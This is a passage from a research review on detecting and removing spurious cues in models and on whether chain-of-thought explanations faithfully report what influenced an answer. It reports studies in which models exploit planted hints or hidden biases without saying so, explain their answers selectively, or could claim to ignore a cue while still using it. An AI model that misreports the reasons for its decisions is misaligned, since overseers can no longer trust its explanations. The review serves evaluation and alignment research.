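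On a dataset of toxic online comments, the search found words for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, missing only men and women. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used human group labels. When the researchers replaced the proposed patterns with single words chosen by their correlation with the label, keeping the same statistical checks, accuracy was 68.2%. But with a different correction method, a simple list of such words did better than the proposed patterns.

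A confirmed pattern may still be a legitimate cue. In the toxicity data, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. Such insults are often a good reason to call a comment toxic. Part of the effect may come from BERT relying too heavily on particular words, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use them.

The researchers also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. They found that preference was linked to answer length, formatting and apologetic refusals. None of the 95 candidates passed the statistical test in the part of the collection about instructions with precise requirements. There may have been no surface cue to find, or there may have been one that couldn't be expressed in a line of code. This kind of search can easily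 test for length, but it can miss flattery, which depends on meaning.

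## Which approach can a model satisfy while still using the cue?

After trying to remove a cue, a developer still has to check whether the model has stopped using it. Each approach has its own usual sign of success, but a model can often show that sign while still using the cue. The table uses the restaurant reviews to show one easy way this can happen with each approach.

| Approach | Usual sign of success | How a model can show it and still use the exclamation mark |
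|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The reply claims to follow the instruction | State that punctuation played no part |
| Written principles | The model knows the principle | Recite it when asked |
| Attribution penalty | Low attribution to the mark | Rely on capital letters that tend to come with the mark |
| Written reasons | The reasons are about the meal | Pick the verdict by the mark, then find a dish to praise or blame |
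| Verbal feedback built into training | The model reproduces the revised ratings | Copy any reliance on the mark left in those ratings |
| Counterexamples | The model labels edited reviews correctly | Recognise edited reviews and treat them differently |

Some of this has already happened in experiments. Google DeepMind's first midtrained models could name their traits but didn't reliably show them. The image models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested named a rule far more often than they followed it. In Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, the method with the best diagnoses had the worst attribution maps. More generally, attributions can change while predictions stay the same.

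### Why decisions are harder to fake than words

A model can make the same statement about a cue whatever verdict it gives. For example, a model that rates "The soup was cold!" as positive because of the exclamation mark can add "I ignored the punctuation" without changing the rating. If training scores only the statement, it doesn't reward the model for changing anything else.

With counterexamples, the developer scores the model's ratings, so the reasons the model writes for them don't change its error count. Suppose the developer adds a copy of each of the 1,000 reviews with the mark reversed and the label unchanged. A model that follows the mark now makes 1,000 errors in 2,000 reviews, while one that follows the content makes 200.

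The advantage of counterexample data comes from what training scores. A written instruction can have the same advantage if it is used to revise the answers a model trains on, as in Constitutional AI, and the revised answers go against the cue.

Scoring a model's decisions still fails when the edits are too narrow. In the case Joshi and He worked out, incomplete edits do more harm than good unless the edited features have at least about 77% of the good features' combined strength. On their yes-or-no questions, adding more edited data lowered performance on questions from another source, probably because the model was fitting a few types of edit. Edits can also cover too few forms of the cue. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a single wording of the cue, the benefit was weaker.

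### When the model can recognise an edit

The other weakness is that edited text may look different from ordinary text. Suppose the originals all contain a typo, and the program that makes the 1,000 copies also corrects the spelling. The model can follow the exclamation mark in reviews with typos and do the opposite in reviews without typos. This rule is right in 950 originals and 950 copies, so it makes 100 mistakes, half as many as the content rule. It also passes a reversed-cue test if the same program made the test reviews.

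The rule works only if the model is very good at spotting edits. If it recognises originals and copies with accuracy a, the rule is right in a share

0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)

of the reviews, which exceeds the content rule's 90% only when a is above 94.4%. At the 77.3% accuracy that BERT reached in spotting human-revised film reviews, the rule would be right in only about 75% of the restaurant reviews. A model that adds up evidence could still use the mark where a text looks clearly edited or clearly original, so partial recognition isn't harmless.

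Language models leave such traces when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and nothing else. It nearly always corrected typos as well. When they had texts rewritten a second time to reverse the change, a reward model's scores didn't return to their original values, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

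Unintended changes in a rewrite also distort measurements of how much a cue matters. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, better spelling adds 0.5 and flattery adds 0.3. A rewrite that adds flattery and also fixes the spelling scores 2.8, so flattery appears to add 0.8. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text a second time to remove the added attribute. In this example, the second rewrite scores 2.5 because it keeps the better spelling, and the difference between the two rewrites is 0.3, the correct value for flattery.

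Rewriting twice works if the side effects are the same in both directions of the edit and simply add to the score. It would fail if the rewriting model also made answers longer when adding flattery but not when removing it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites this way when they measured reward models' biases.

Failed edits leave another kind of trace. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech using counterexamples from people and from three language models. On hate speech from new sources, human edits helped most, and ChatGPT's helped almost as much. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Edits from the other two models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, worked poorly, largely because many didn't change the text enough to flip the label.

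Polyjuice changed "engineering" to "managers" in the original text "I do not like female engineering teachers". The result was garbled and still sexist, but the training data labelled it as not sexist. A classifier could learn from such cases that garbled wording means a text is not sexist.

Another weakness of the sexism data was that every edited text had the label "not sexist", so any trace of editing predicted the label. People had turned sexist texts into non-sexist ones but not the reverse, and the researchers kept the machine edits to the same direction for a fair comparison. In the restaurant example, a developer can avoid this problem by editing both positive and negative reviews.

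Checking the edits one at a time won't reveal a trace they share. Román Jaimes used language models to judge whether each edit was accurate and natural, but an edit can pass such a check and still contain a phrase that appears in hundreds of others. Banning a known trace may not be enough either. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that people told to rewrite inference pairs without negation may find another shortcut.

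Repeating the test with a second editor gives a better check. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measured how descriptions of a photograph changed when an image model removed an object. That model might also have changed other parts of the picture, so the researchers repeated the test with a very different image model. The gap they had found between people and models remained. For text, the developer can also test on natural exceptions, which contain no edits.

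### Do stated reasons match the actual influence?

Reading a model's written reasoning would be an easy way to check whether it used a cue if models reliably mentioned the cues they used. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts with a planted cue, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but that the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the cues. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) notes that the models interpreted the other evidence selectively to support the answer the cue favoured.

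Later studies tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. Young reports that in a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

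Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was a user's opinion, the rate was only 53.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

These rates depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement, so small differences between models mean little. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. The classifiers agreed least on hints from users.

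Where a model mentions the hint also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint in either. Someone who read only the answers would have missed about two thirds of the cases. An answer is usually much shorter than the thinking behind it, so a model that leaves out the hint isn't necessarily trying to hide it.

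The same gap appears with cues that nobody planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest factors that might affect decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. They edited each application to add or remove one factor. They recorded an unstated bias if the edits changed significantly more of a model's decisions in one direction than in the other, and that model cited the factor in at most 30% of the changed cases.

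One such factor for Claude Sonnet 4 was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it described the applicant's debt as too high in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

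Arcuschin and colleagues count a model as citing a factor even if it says the factor didn't matter. That works for finding factors that models never discuss. But a developer checking whether a correction worked should treat "I ignored the religion" as a failure whenever changing the religion changes the decision.

### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a cue without being false, because any short explanation must leave things out. They took explanations that failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those explanations had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

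They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. This doesn't show that a single explanation, which is all a user normally sees, is likely to mention the hint. If each had only a 13% chance of doing so, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. Explanations hardly ever mentioned hints in the form of metadata or black squares, however many the researchers sampled.

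A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed other models a question and the answer that the tested model had given. The other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. The score is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

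If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the score is 0.25. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer.

But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. So explanations that are useful on average can still mislead a developer about the particular cue they are trying to remove.

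### Training a model to admit that it used the cue

Hase and Potts train models to give explanations that make their answers predictable. They give a model a question with a cue and the same question without it. A second model reads the first model's explanation for the question with the cue and predicts the first model's answer to the question without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its explanation to say how the cue affected it. Hase and Potts then train the first model on explanations that lead to the right prediction.

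They score this by how often an observer notices the cue's influence when it is there (recall) and how often the observer correctly sees none when there is none (specificity):

G = √(recall × specificity).

A model can't get a good score by always blaming the cue, since its specificity would be zero. On the inference data, recall for gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training worked much better than any of the prompts tried, including one that described the test to the model. It also carried over to cues that weren't in the training data, raising Qwen3-235B's score on them from 35% to 70%. For cues that argued against an option, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

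The training doesn't stop the model using the cue, and Hase and Potts don't intend it to. In one example, after training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then said it would change its answer to match the user's view. Before training, it gave the same answer without mentioning the user's influence. A developer could use such a model to find decisions that need correcting, but would still have to correct them.

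Explanation training raises another question, which is whether the reports stay accurate when the model's behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to report how its answer would change without the hint. For a report e on question q, and an answer y to an ordinary input x, the training loss averages

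−log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)).

The first term trains the model to give the report that matches its behavior before training. The second measures how much its answers differ from the original model's, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Because the second term covers questions with and without the hint, it tends to preserve the model's original reliance on the hint.

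The answers still shifted somewhat during training, so Guo and colleagues could test whether the reports matched the model's new behaviour or its old behaviour. The reports matched the new behaviour 88% of the time and the old behaviour 78.5% of the time, although all the training reports described the old behaviour. Where the two behaviours differed, the reports matched the new one in 79% of cases, compared with 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Without the second term, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

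Guo and colleagues then taught the model answers to invented nonsense questions, without training it on any reports about them. It correctly reported how the hint affected its answers to these questions 90.5% of the time. On nonsense questions it had not been trained on, its reports were correct 79.8% of the time. A model trained on the original reports but not on the nonsense questions did no better than chance at predicting this behaviour.

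This may not be self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models could have done this without consulting their internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, found that frontier models do have special access to their own behaviour, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

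If a model's report were based only on the input, it would stay the same after the model stopped using the cue, so it couldn't show whether a correction had worked. Guo and colleagues' results count against the idea that the reports are based only on the input. When they trained a separate copy of the original model to explain the first model's new behaviour, the copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the first model.

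However, they trained each model on only one kind of cue and didn't try to remove the hint's influence. This method would also have a problem if a correction succeeded. If the hint never changes the answer, the right report is always "would not change", and a model can learn to repeat that regardless of its behaviour.

### A common test

Developers can compare all these approaches by giving the corrected models the same four tests. A model that relies on an instruction keeps it in the prompt, and the others get an ordinary prompt. For the exclamation mark, the tests could be:

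1. A reversed-cue test on 1,000 natural reviews, in which the mark agrees with the label only 50 times.
2. A scope test with 200 requests to judge how excited a reviewer sounds, where the mark is fair evidence. The score is the share of answers that stay the same as before the correction.
3. A new surface form, made by replacing every "!" in the reversed-cue test with "!!!". Whoever designs the correction shouldn't know which form the test will use.
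4. A comparison of stated reasons with measured influence. The developer adds or removes the mark in 1,000 reviews, counts how many verdicts change, and checks whether the model's reasons admit the mark's influence in those cases. Claims of influence where the verdict didn't change count as errors too.

The next table gives scores for two invented models. The first has learned to recite "I judge the meal and ignore punctuation", but it follows the exclamation mark in 800 of every 1,000 reviews and the content in the rest. The second was trained on counterexamples with a single exclamation mark. It ignores a single mark but follows "!!!" in 600 of every 1,000 reviews.

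| Test | Ideal model | Invented model that recites the rule | Invented model trained on one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews, for comparison | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Reversed cue, "!" | 90% | 22% | 90% |
| Scope, answers unchanged | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Reversed cue, "!!!" | 90% | 22% | 39% |
| Verdicts changed by "!" | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Changes that the reasons admit | – | 0 | – |
| Verdicts changed by "!!!" | 0 | 800 | 600 |
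| Changes that the reasons admit | – | 0 | 30 |

The model that recites the rule does best on ordinary reviews, because the mark still helps there. It also does well on the scope test, but only because the correction changed so little. Averaging the four tests would let its scope score offset its failure on the reversed cue, so the developer should set a separate passing threshold for each test, such as scoring within five points of the ideal model.

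The model trained on one form would pass if the developer tested only "!". The reasons it gives wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they don't mention the mark in 570 of the 600 verdicts that "!!!" changes. The developer could add counterexamples with "!!!" and other forms, but would then need to hold out a different form for the next test, such as an exclamation mark in the middle of a review.
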